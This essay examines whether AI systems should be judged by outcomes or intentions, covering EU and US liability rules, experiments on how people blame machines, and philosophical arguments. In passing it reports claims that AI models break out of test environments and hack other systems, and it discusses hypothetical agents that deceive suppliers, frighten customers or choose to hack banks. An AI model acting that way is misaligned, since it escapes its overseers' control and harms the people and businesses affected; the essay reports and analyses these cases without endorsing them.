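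The victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, without having to show that the manufacturer was careless. If a robot lawnmower injures a child, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that its engineers were careful. But the injury alone does not prove a defect, and a court has to consider how people could be expected to use the mower and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect.

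A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the product's technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer disobeys an order to disclose evidence. These presumptions deal with opacity without attributing an intention to anyone. They would not help the senator, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

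The EU's AI Act refers to intention in its ban on manipulative AI systems, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. According to an explanatory recital, the company need not have intended the harm either.

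This avoids part of the dispute over how to define deception. If a chatbot learns from its sales training to frighten elderly customers into ruinous investments, the regulator can act on the effect without testing what the chatbot believes or wants. A false claim that a coat is waterproof would probably not do enough harm to count. Even a harmful effect is not always enough, because the same recital excludes distortions caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or mitigated. The company faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As with a deodand, the money does not go to the person who was harmed.

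### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI, but members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI safety and liability. One is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of the bill in November, which included civil penalties for companies that break the bill's safety rules (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. The sponsors released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

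*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft, like two rival bills, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The power to block a model would depend on what the model might do, not on what it intends. The break-outs Jacobs described also raise the question of who should pay for harm. If an agent leaves its test environment and damages a stranger's computers, its developer may truthfully say that nobody told the agent to do so. Lawmakers could reject that defence, but they would still have to decide whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution should pay.

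American proposals on liability differ on that point. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under the AI LEAD Act (in the copy on congress.wiki), a person claiming a defective design would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. This test is close to asking whether the developer was careful, even though the claim is formally about the product.

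The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a bill for American states that goes furthest. Developers of the most advanced models would pay for catastrophic harms even if the victim could not prove negligence or a defect. This is the only approach here that makes liability depend almost entirely on the outcome, and it does so only for catastrophes. A second bill drafted by the institute would treat these models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Someone who buys an ox can watch how it behaves, but the institute argues that companies further down the supply chain have little ability to test or safeguard a model they did not build.

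## How people judge machines in experiments

Lawmakers can decide to hold someone responsible for a machine's harm regardless of what the machine intended, and ordinary people may do something similar without deciding to. After more than 80 randomized comparisons, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) concluded in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This claim describes how people judge, not how they should, and it could be true whether or not machines have intentions. Later experiments support a weaker version, in which people give more weight to harm when a machine causes it, but what the machine knew or chose still makes a large difference to their judgments.

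### The same act by a person and by a machine

Each comparison used a short story in two versions, which differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 5,904 Americans online and assigned them at random. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version, and nobody saw both versions of the same story. In one story, an excavator digs through a grave that its driver has not noticed. In the other version, the excavator is autonomous and fails to detect the grave. People judged the action more harmful and more wrong when the excavator was autonomous.

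In another story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm has to choose a plan. One plan is certain to save half the town, and the other has a 50% chance of saving everyone. When the riskier plan failed, people judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician and were less likely to say they would have done the same. They also thought better of the politician when the riskier plan succeeded, but judged the two about equally for choosing the cautious plan. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give the politician credit for trying to do the right thing but see the algorithm's failure as a defect. Judging by outcomes explains why people judged the algorithm harshly after the failure, but not why they gave it less credit for saving everyone.

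People were harsher on a self-driving car than on a human driver when a falling tree or a person jumping into the road caused a crash, and they rated the car's action as more intentional. But in stories about discrimination in hiring and university admissions, people judged a biased human more harshly than a biased algorithm. They also gave a human more credit than an algorithm for correcting somebody else's bias.

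Hidalgo and colleagues explain these differences with a second principle. People tend to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a human, but a moderate amount to a machine. They can therefore excuse a driver's crash as pure bad luck and hold a biased manager fully responsible, but they do neither for a machine.

### Harm, intention and their product

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested the claim again with 625 valid responses from people in the UK. Participants read nine stories about "Alice", most of them from the earlier book. In one, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian, and in another she plagiarises song lyrics. The researchers described Alice as a human to some participants and as a machine to others. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was.

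The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts wrongness (W) from harm (H), intention (I) and the product of the two, with each rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

- For a human, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- For a machine, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The equation includes the product HI, which allows intention to matter more when the harm is greater. For a serious accident, with H = 0.8 and I = 0.1, the equation gives 0.161 + 0.163 + 0.037 + 0.018, or about 0.38, for a human and 0.199 + 0.267 + 0.022 + 0.013, or about 0.50, for a machine. If the same harm is deliberate, with I = 0.9, the predictions are 0.82 for a human and 0.77 for a machine. People therefore judge the machine more harshly for the accident and the human slightly more harshly for the deliberate harm. At this harm level, the two predictions are equal when I is about 0.67.

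People still consider intention when they judge machines. Making an act deliberate adds 0.27 to its predicted wrongness for a machine and 0.44 for a human, so intention matters about three-fifths as much for machines as for humans. These figures contradict Hidalgo's claim, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is "irrelevant" when people judge machines.

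The slogan is more accurate as a claim that intention has the larger effect on judgments of humans and harm the larger effect on judgments of machines. When harm is at its median of 0.4, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.46 to the wrongness of a human's act and 0.28 to a machine's. When intention is at its median of 0.2, going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.25 for a human and 0.37 for a machine.

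The book's data give less support to the half of the slogan about humans. Across more than 27,000 responses, perceived harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in judgments of humans as well as machines. Adding intention and its product with harm raised the figure to 48% for humans and 43% for machines. Intention alone explained at most 2%, but this understates its importance because a deliberate act can be at either end of the scale, which ran from extremely right to extremely wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that their slogan is a simplification.

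A more basic problem with using these equations to compare outcomes and intentions is that H is a participant's opinion of the harm, not the outcome itself. People rated the machine's action as more harmful even though the outcome was identical in both versions of the excavator story. They may have thought the action was harmful partly because they thought it was wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues call their treatment of these ratings a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it don't believe.

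The intention rating is also ambiguous. Participants rated how intentional the *action* was, not what the agent was aiming at. Alice digs intentionally but does not intentionally dig up a grave, just as Anscombe's man did not intentionally saw Smith's plank. A participant could have been rating either description of what Alice did. In the tsunami story, the agent chooses the riskier plan deliberately but aims to save everyone, so a high intention score can go with a good aim or a bad one.

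### Machines that seem more capable

Zhang and colleagues also varied how they described the machine. Some participants read that it had a lot of agency, meaning the ability to plan and act, and others read that it had little. The researchers separately varied its "experience", the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. Their simplified equations, which keep only the effects they considered reliable, give the following predictions for the same two cases.

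| Who acted | Serious accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | Serious deliberate harm (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with more agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine with less agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Describing the machine as more capable moved people's judgments most of the way towards the human pattern, while describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. People seem to adjust how much intention matters according to what they think the agent can do, which counts against the idea that they have one moral standard for humans and another for machines.

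The evidence that people more readily forgive a capable machine's accidents is stronger than the evidence that they care more about its intentions. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a version of their model that allows for some participants judging more harshly than others. In that version, harm again mattered less for the more capable machine when the act was mostly unintentional. But intention also mattered less for that machine, unless the harm was near the top of the scale.

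### Robots and runaway trains

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues had earlier found a different contrast between people and robots. In their version of the trolley problem, a train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman (or, in another version, an advanced repair robot) switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Across two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed it more than the man for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to divert the train, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

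Hidalgo and colleagues think their principle explains this result, because someone who judges machines by outcomes will want the robot to save the larger number. That is possible, but the experiment did not vary intention. As Scheutz and Malle note, the single miner's death is a side effect whether a person or a robot is at the switch. Participants may have thought that a robot has a different duty from a person. A better test would describe a robot that tried to save the four miners but failed because the switch was broken. If people judge robots only by outcomes, they should blame that robot as much as one that never tried.

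The size of the difference is also uncertain. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. But Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the original pattern again in three more studies. In those studies, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but they blamed mechanical-looking robots more than a human for letting the four miners die.

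### The employee, the company and the robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, separated knowledge from outcome by stating both in the story, as in the example of Grace and the coffee. "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Each of 513 Americans read one of the 12 versions.

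The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained, after setting aside the variation that the other factors explained.

| Judgment | What Jarvis knew | What happened | Who Jarvis was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Blame | 22% | 0.2% | 4% |

Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgments far more than the outcome did, and it affected judgments of the robot in much the same way as judgments of the employee. This is strong evidence that people don't judge machines only by outcomes. However, it concerns foresight rather than intention, because the pollution was a foreseen side effect of growing more potatoes. Participants tended to disagree that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, whether Jarvis was the robot or the employee.

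Participants blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee in all four combinations of knowledge and outcome. A company is not human either, so being non-human is apparently not enough to make people judge an agent by outcomes. But participants may have been imagining the company's staff when they judged it, and the experiment can't rule this out.

When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the employee or the company. It also received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, the opposite of what judging by outcomes would predict. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they resist letting the robot take the blame. Hidalgo and colleagues had similarly found that, in stories about offensive advertisements, people placed more of the responsibility on the company that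 commissioned the advertisement if an AI system had designed it than if a human had.

This reversal needs more testing. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and could have been due to chance when it did not. Participants also judged only Jarvis, so the study did not test whether they blamed anybody else instead.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who said the robot "knew" about the pollution meant it literally. They asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, including that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, and that Jarvis had information. Participants did not agree more strongly with the cautious wordings for the robot than for the employee, which suggests that they were not speaking figuratively when they said the robot knew. But the story had told them that the robot knew, so their agreement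 may partly show that they had read it carefully.

### Blame shared between users and AI

When AI causes harm, people are usually involved too, such as the user who gave the instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about an incident in which someone hacks into bank accounts and steals money. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking. Participants rated blame for the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could raise one rating without lowering the other.

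| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the user to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and the user decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

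In each of the first three rows, the AI hacks the banks and people lose money, but its blame rises from 47 to 74 when it chooses the crime itself. Someone who judged only by the outcome would have no reason to treat these cases differently. It made no further difference whether the AI also chose the goal, which suggests that people mainly cared about who decided to do something illegal.

People give 87 points of blame to a human who follows an instruction to hack banks, but 47 to an AI that follows the same instruction. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse. That would be a reason to blame the AI less, but it would not matter to someone who judged only by results.

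A further study added the company that developed the AI. The company had either ignored a security test or failed to run one. Participants then blamed the user less, especially when the AI had chosen the hacking, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. They also blamed the user less when the AI was divided into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. With this division, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28 when the AI chose the hacking, although the user had done nothing different.

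### Mock jurors

Jurors often have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, so they must make a choice that Carro and Lagnado's participants could avoid. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintentional harm. Each judged two of four stories. In one, an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI system, which later leaks it. In another, an AI agent deletes a business's data. The researchers first taught the jurors to ask whether each party had been careless, had contributed to the harm and could have foreseen it.

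About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data. The figures were only 16% and 10% in two stories where the company that deployed the AI had not contributed to the harm. Some jurors judged the AI for negligence, explicitly asking whether it had shown reasonable care.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. If a company is responsible for its AI in the way an employer is for an employee, it should take over the AI's whole share. One juror wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors shifted some of its share to the user or the victim instead.

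Much of this was probably arithmetic, since removing one party and scaling up the others raises everyone's share. Beyond that increase, jurors still gave extra fault to the user or the victim in 27% of the judgments. One juror gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. If real jurors behave like this, a victim could lose compensation because the jury had wanted to blame a machine. Stuart and Kneer may therefore be right that people look for a responsible human, but people don't always choose the one who built or sold the machine.

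### Why the results conflict

In these experiments, people sometimes judge a machine more harshly than a human, sometimes less harshly and sometimes about the same, partly because the researchers asked for different judgments. Stuart and Kneer found that people judged the robot's act and the employee's almost equally wrong but blamed the two differently. The type of judgment also matters when people judge other people, because the outcome affects punishment more than wrongness. The equations of Hidalgo and his colleagues predict only wrongness, so we cannot use them to estimate how much people blame a machine.

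That does not explain every conflict. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took moral wrongs that people said they had seen AI systems commit and rewrote them with human wrongdoers. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. Showing them the contrasting version made no significant difference. Participants often said that the AI was programmed and so had not meant to do wrong. They described humans either as fully responsible or as innocent because of a mistake, which fits the second principle of Hidalgo and colleagues.

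Differences in perceived intention can reconcile this result with the harsher judgments of machines in accidents. Suppose people think a biased manager and a biased algorithm do equal harm, at 0.8, but rate the manager's intention at 0.7 and the algorithm's at 0.4. The equations of Zhang and colleagues then predict a wrongness of 0.71 for the manager and 0.60 for the algorithm. People who excuse an AI because it was only following its program are therefore taking intention into account. In the crash caused by a falling tree, by contrast, people see little intention in the human driver and excuse the driver for that reason, but they don't excuse the self-driving car in the same way.

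The wording of a story also affects how people judge the agent in it. In seven experiments, *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) compared stories in which a robot or human brought about good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's mental states, people held both the robot and the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave both agents more praise for good consequences and considered those more intentional. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the mental descriptions may not account for the whole reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about results from any single story, including the one in which Jarvis "knows" about the pollution.

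The type of machine probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and their ratings of how far each AI could act morally or immorally varied considerably. An excavator that fails to notice a grave is very different from an AI agent that decides to rob a bank, so one rule for "machines" is unlikely to fit both. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that people will forgive more accidents as machines come to seem more capable.

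But that prediction depends on people applying their general views of AI to the case they are judging. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how much the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves and feel. The answers were at most weakly related to how much fault the jurors had assigned to the AI in the stories.

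## The arguments for judging non-human agents by outcomes

The volunteers in these experiments seldom judged machines by outcomes alone, but perhaps they should have. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons for judging animals, companies and machines this way, though they differ on what they mean by "outcomes". Suppose a hospital robot skips its usual label check to save a few seconds and delivers the wrong drug to a ward, where a nurse notices the mistake before anyone swallows the drug.

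| Standard | What matters | Verdict on the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | What in fact happened | Harmless, apart from a wasted trip |
| Expected results | How likely and how large the benefits and harms were, compared with the alternatives | Wrong, because the risk outweighed a few saved seconds |
| Standard of care | Whether the conduct reached a required minimum | Wrong, if reasonable care includes checking the label |

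Expected results and a standard of care lead to the same judgment here, but they can lead to different ones. A robot that scans each label once may meet the standard even if scanning twice would have slightly better expected results. It is also unclear whose care should count. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) mentions the idea of a "reasonable robot", which would replace the reasonable person when courts judge an AI agent's conduct. A court could instead ask whether the hospital or the manufacturer was careful. These standards are easy to confuse because none of them considers what the robot was aiming at, but an argument for one may not support the others.

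### If there are no intentions to judge

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. We must judge an act either by the agent's intention or by its outcome.
2. Non-human agents have no intentions.
3. So we must judge their acts by the outcome.

The second premise is doubtful, since dogs, companies and some AI agents have aims by some philosophers' standards. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, because we can also decline to judge at all. A storm has no intentions, for example, but nobody thinks it acts wrongly when it drowns forty people.

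A defender can reply that a self-driving car is not much like a storm. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) argues that being hit by such a car is morally different from being struck by lightning or attacked by a shark, because people have a right not to be harmed, and violating a right usually creates a duty to compensate the victim. But philosophers usually hold that a right is violated only when somebody breaches a duty, and the car has no duties. Thomson once argued that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. McMahan objected that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right, and Eggert doubts that Thomson's view can be defended for machines either.

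A simpler difference between the car and the lightning is that people built the car and put it on the road. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, start from the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. They think software agents have produced a hybrid of the two. If so, the human part of the hybrid is a reason to judge the designers by what they could have expected, not to judge the car by what happened.

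The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves have a better version of the argument, summarised in The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the book in which it appears. They argue that an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. This is plausible if prohibitions such as double effect bind only moral agents, since we could then assess a robot's actions only by the value of what they bring about. But they add that it might still be wrong for human beings, who are moral agents, to build a consequentialist robot.

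One familiar objection to utilitarianism loses its force when the agent is a machine. Bernard Williams complained that the theory requires people to set aside the attachments that make their lives worth living. A man who can save either his wife or a stranger should not need to work out first whether saving his wife is permissible. Grau (2010) points out in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* that designers can build a robot without such attachments, so it would have nothing to set aside. In cases like Transplant, a surgeon kills one patient to save five, and the victim's complaint is just as good when the surgeon is a robot. Grau is more cautious about dismissing objections based on these cases.

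Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, also deny that today's machines are moral agents. They think it is misleading to talk about what a robot ought to do, except perhaps in the sense that a toaster ought to toast bread. They think we should ask instead what people ought to program it to do. A programmer gives the robot a disposition, which it may act on many times or never, rather than performing a single act.

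In the main example, three unconscious patients with different blood types have a disease that will soon reach one of three equally likely stages. Each stage spares one patient and kills the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the patient who would have lived. A doctor who knows the stage would knowingly kill that patient to save the others, and most people object to that. But someone who programs a robot in advance to give the drug cuts every patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, which seems permissible. The robot will then do something that would arguably be wrong for a doctor who knows the stage.

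Francis and Karhu also imagine police robots that respond to any kidnapping by killing everyone present, including the hostages. If all would-be kidnappers know this, there may never be another kidnapping. The program's expected results could be excellent even though the act it prescribes is appalling. These examples support judging a program by the results expected when someone writes it. But that means judging the choice of the programmer, who undoubtedly has intentions.

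### If intentions cannot be known

A more modest argument grants that non-human agents may have intentions:

1. We can fairly judge an agent by its intentions only if we can find out what they are.
2. Nobody can find out what an animal, a company or a machine intends.
3. Anybody can see the outcome.
4. So we should judge these agents by outcomes.

The obvious objection is that nobody can see a person's intentions either, and courts have inferred them from weapons and conduct since biblical times. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts infer an AI system's intentions from the goals it pursues, and compares this with how they already establish a company's intent. It treats a system's objective function, the formula that training optimises, as an even more direct sign of purpose. But a system can learn a different goal from the one it was trained to achieve. The CoinRun program was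 trained to reach the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

Machines are easier to investigate than people in one respect, because an engineer can rerun a program from the same starting point with one detail changed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that engineers wrote the beliefs, desires and intentions of some older programs explicitly into their code, so anyone can look them up instead of inferring them. Systems that learn from data don't contain an explicit list of this kind.

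A defender of the argument could say that inferring human intentions works only because people resemble one another. Jurors can guess why a man with a crowbar was in a stranger's kitchen at midnight because they know what would have brought them there. A language model might write the same sentence as a liar for a different reason. This is a good reason to be less confident about a machine's aims than about a person's, but not to ignore whatever evidence there is.

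Outcomes can be hard to see too. If a hiring program wrongly rejects the best applicant, she and the employer may never learn of the mistake. Judging by outcomes also requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

Since none of the three outcome standards requires proof of intention, the argument does not favour any of them over the others.

### What the judgment is for

People judge one another for many reasons, including to express resentment and to decide whom to trust. Judging a dog or a robot may have narrower purposes:

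1. We judge non-human agents in order to compensate victims, deter further harm and repair whatever went wrong.
2. These purposes depend on the harm, not on what the agent intended.
3. So we should judge non-human agents by outcomes.

The second premise is most plausible when applied to compensation. A broken leg costs the same to treat whatever the robot intended, so actual results are the right measure of the victim's loss, though they don't determine who should pay for it.

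A fine can deter a manufacturer from carelessness, but the manufacturer can control only the expected harm in advance. Penalising the machine itself could work only if the machine had aims that the penalty frustrated. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way of identifying AI agents and holding them liable, considers the objection that penalties would be useless against something that feels no fear or pain. It replies that agents are goal-oriented in a purely behavioural sense, because they act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. An agent that pursues low prices might therefore avoid a supplier if dealing with it led to a fine. If this is right, deterring an agent requires it to have aims but not feelings.

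The premise does not hold for repair. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's two delivery robots both took the narrow corridor and knocked a drink off a desk. The hurried robot did so to arrive early, and the messy one to spill the drink. Suppose the office manager responds by moving the desk into the wide corridor. The table uses the same points as before.

| | Score for the narrow corridor | Score for the wide corridor, with the drink | What the robot does |
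|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried robot | 10 | 3 | Takes the narrow corridor and spills nothing |
| Messy robot | 4 | 9 | Takes the wide corridor and spills the drink |

The robots had identical records until then, so a manager who looked only at outcomes would have expected the same repair to work on both. Moving the desk fixes the hurried robot, but the messy robot needs different rewards. Similarly, an owner whose dog bites only to guard its food can feed it in another room, but that won't help with a dog that bites because strangers frighten it.

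The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes mistake civilians for combatants, or combatants for civilians, and will then need some internal state that prompts them to revise the representations behind the mistake. The article calls this state "machine guilt". A robot that registered only that a civilian had died could not identify which representations to revise.

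The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that responsibility is harder to assign in a complex system. A list of outcomes cannot provide that account. The entry also reports Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing as computers become more complex and harder for people to control directly.

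When a system selects its actions because they lead to some result, that result is part of the explanation of what it did. An engineer who leaves it out may replace a working camera. Engineers do not need to mention aims, though, to repair faults such as a worn brake or a dirty camera.

### Liberty and states of mind

Ayres and Balkin give an argument that applies specifically to AI:

1. The best reason for requiring proof of a person's state of mind is to protect human liberty.
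2. AI programs have no liberty to protect.
3. So the law need not consider a program's state of mind, and can apply an objective standard instead.

Ayres and Balkin's main evidence for the first premise is American free speech law. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must prove that he had some subjective understanding that his statements were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that this rule would protect some people who don't deserve it, but reasoned that without it, people unsure where the law drew the line would avoid saying things they had a right to say. Ayres and Balkin point out that programs don't stay silent out of fear, so this reason for the rule doesn't apply to them.

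However, liability can frighten the people responsible for the program, and their liberty matters too. If a company has to pay whenever its model says something false about a senator, it may stop the model from discussing senators at all. This would harm voters who wanted to ask about a senator's record, though not the model.

Ayres and Balkin discuss part of this objection. They acknowledge that freedom of speech protects listeners as well as speakers, but reply that American courts generally apply the same standard whether they are considering speakers or listeners. A newspaper that knowingly prints a lie about a senator cannot defend itself by saying that its readers wanted to hear it. This shows that listeners' rights do not require courts to look for a state of mind in the program, but voters could still lose something if companies became too cautious. The better answer is that Ayres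 and Balkin want companies to take reasonable care, not to pay for every falsehood, so a company that has tested and filtered its model can let it talk about senators. Their argument therefore supports a standard of care rather than judging by actual results, which would threaten the liberty that the argument starts from.

The first premise is also too narrow. If a woman takes a stranger's umbrella because it looks like hers, convicting her of theft would be unfair, whether or not the conviction made other people afraid of making the same mistake. As far as anyone knows, a program cannot be treated unfairly in this way, so Ayres and Balkin could add fairness to their list without changing their conclusion about AI.

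The argument is harder to extend to companies. The rule that public figures must prove "actual malice" comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the defendants included a newspaper company. Like a chatbot, the company is not human, but the rule protects what its human reporters and editors do through it. The argument therefore depends on whose liberty is at stake, not on whether the defendant is human.

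### Delegation

Another argument concerns people who might use a machine to avoid responsibility:

1. Nobody should owe less care because she uses a machine instead of an employee.
2. If we judged by intention, she often would, because the machine has no intention that anyone could prove.
3. So we should judge what the machine does by its outcome.

Ayres and Balkin state the first premise as a general principle. They apply it to contracts as well as injuries, so a company could not get out of a deal by saying it did not know what its AI agent was agreeing to.

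Some evidence suggests that the danger is real. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. The researchers suggest that involving the AI made selfishness feel easier. Another possible explanation is that selfish people were more likely to choose to involve it.

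The premises, however, imply only that replacing an employee with a machine should not change what a business owes. They therefore support applying whatever standard already applies to people, which is sometimes strict liability and more often reasonable care, rather than judging by outcomes alone. Suppose a shop would owe nothing if a careful assistant bumped into a customer who stepped backwards without looking. It should also owe nothing if a careful robot did the same. Judging the robot only by the customer's injuries would leave the shop worse off for using it.

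Judging the person who delegates is also a more direct way to stop her from escaping blame. If she sends out a program because she expects it to lie for her, she has a guilty state of mind herself. If she doesn't know what it will do, she may be careless. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that people who design or use a program they do not fully understand are taking a risk, so their ignorance does not excuse them.

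Treating machines and employees alike may not be enough. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents could obey every existing law and still do serious damage, because lawmakers did not have the agents' speed and scale in mind. A salesman who phones strangers at dinner time is a nuisance, but a program that phones everyone in the country at that hour could block the emergency lines. This is an argument for a stricter standard of care, based on the harm we should expect from so many calls.

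How much a manufacturer should answer for may also depend on the machine's own aims. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, it is reasonable to hold manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental. An agent that has learned to mislead suppliers to get lower prices can be expected to do it again whenever that would lower the price, whereas one that copied a wrong figure from a spreadsheet may never repeat the mistake. Someone who judged only by the suppliers' losses would treat the two manufacturers alike if those losses were equal.

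### If blame is out of place

Thomson and Scanlon deny that intention affects whether an act is permissible, but they agree with their opponents that it affects blame. This suggests an argument that relies on less disputed ground than the others:

1. The least disputed role of intention is in deciding how much to blame an agent.
2. Blame is out of place when an agent cannot understand or answer for what it does.
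3. So when we judge such an agent, only the act and its effects remain.

Keshet supports the second premise with the example of a man who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure. People don't usually blame him, because the movement didn't express any of his commitments. In Keshet's view, language models never have commitments, so nothing they write expresses one. One can accept Keshet's conclusion about blame without accepting his whole theory. Rowlands, for example, thinks a dog can act from kindness without being responsible for it.

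Believers in double effect think that intention can affect whether an act is permissible, not only whether the agent is to blame. But it is hard to see how a rule about what agents may do could bind an agent that has no duties. McMahan could therefore accept the conclusion about a robot bomber and still hold that a human bomber's intention makes his raid wrong.

A stronger objection is that we sometimes cannot say what an act was without mentioning an intention. Aquinas thought this was true of all moral acts, and it is certainly true of some. A chatbot that calls a leaky coat waterproof has either deceived a customer or misinformed her, depending on its aims and beliefs. One reply is to say only that the chatbot called a leaky coat waterproof. Because "deceived" is partly an accusation, this description leaves out more when the speaker is a salesman than when it is a chatbot that nobody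 is accusing.

The argument gives a reason to judge such agents without blame, but that leaves more to judge than outcomes. If a robot were the surgeon in Transplant, someone who believes in rights could still say that it did something no surgeon should do, however many patients it saved. Even Keshet thinks people can evaluate a model's output against moral standards.

The main objection to judging people by actual results is that it seems unfair to blame Sally more than John because a child happened to be in her way. This objection doesn't apply to driverless cars. If two identical cars drive equally dangerously and only one hits a child, it is unfair to nobody to say that car drove worse. But that verdict would be useless to an engineer, who should recall both cars.

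The argument applies more easily to dogs and robots than to companies. A company can give its reasons, apologise and rewrite its rules, so blaming it is not obviously a mistake. If it makes sense to blame a company, it also makes sense to consider what the company was trying to achieve.

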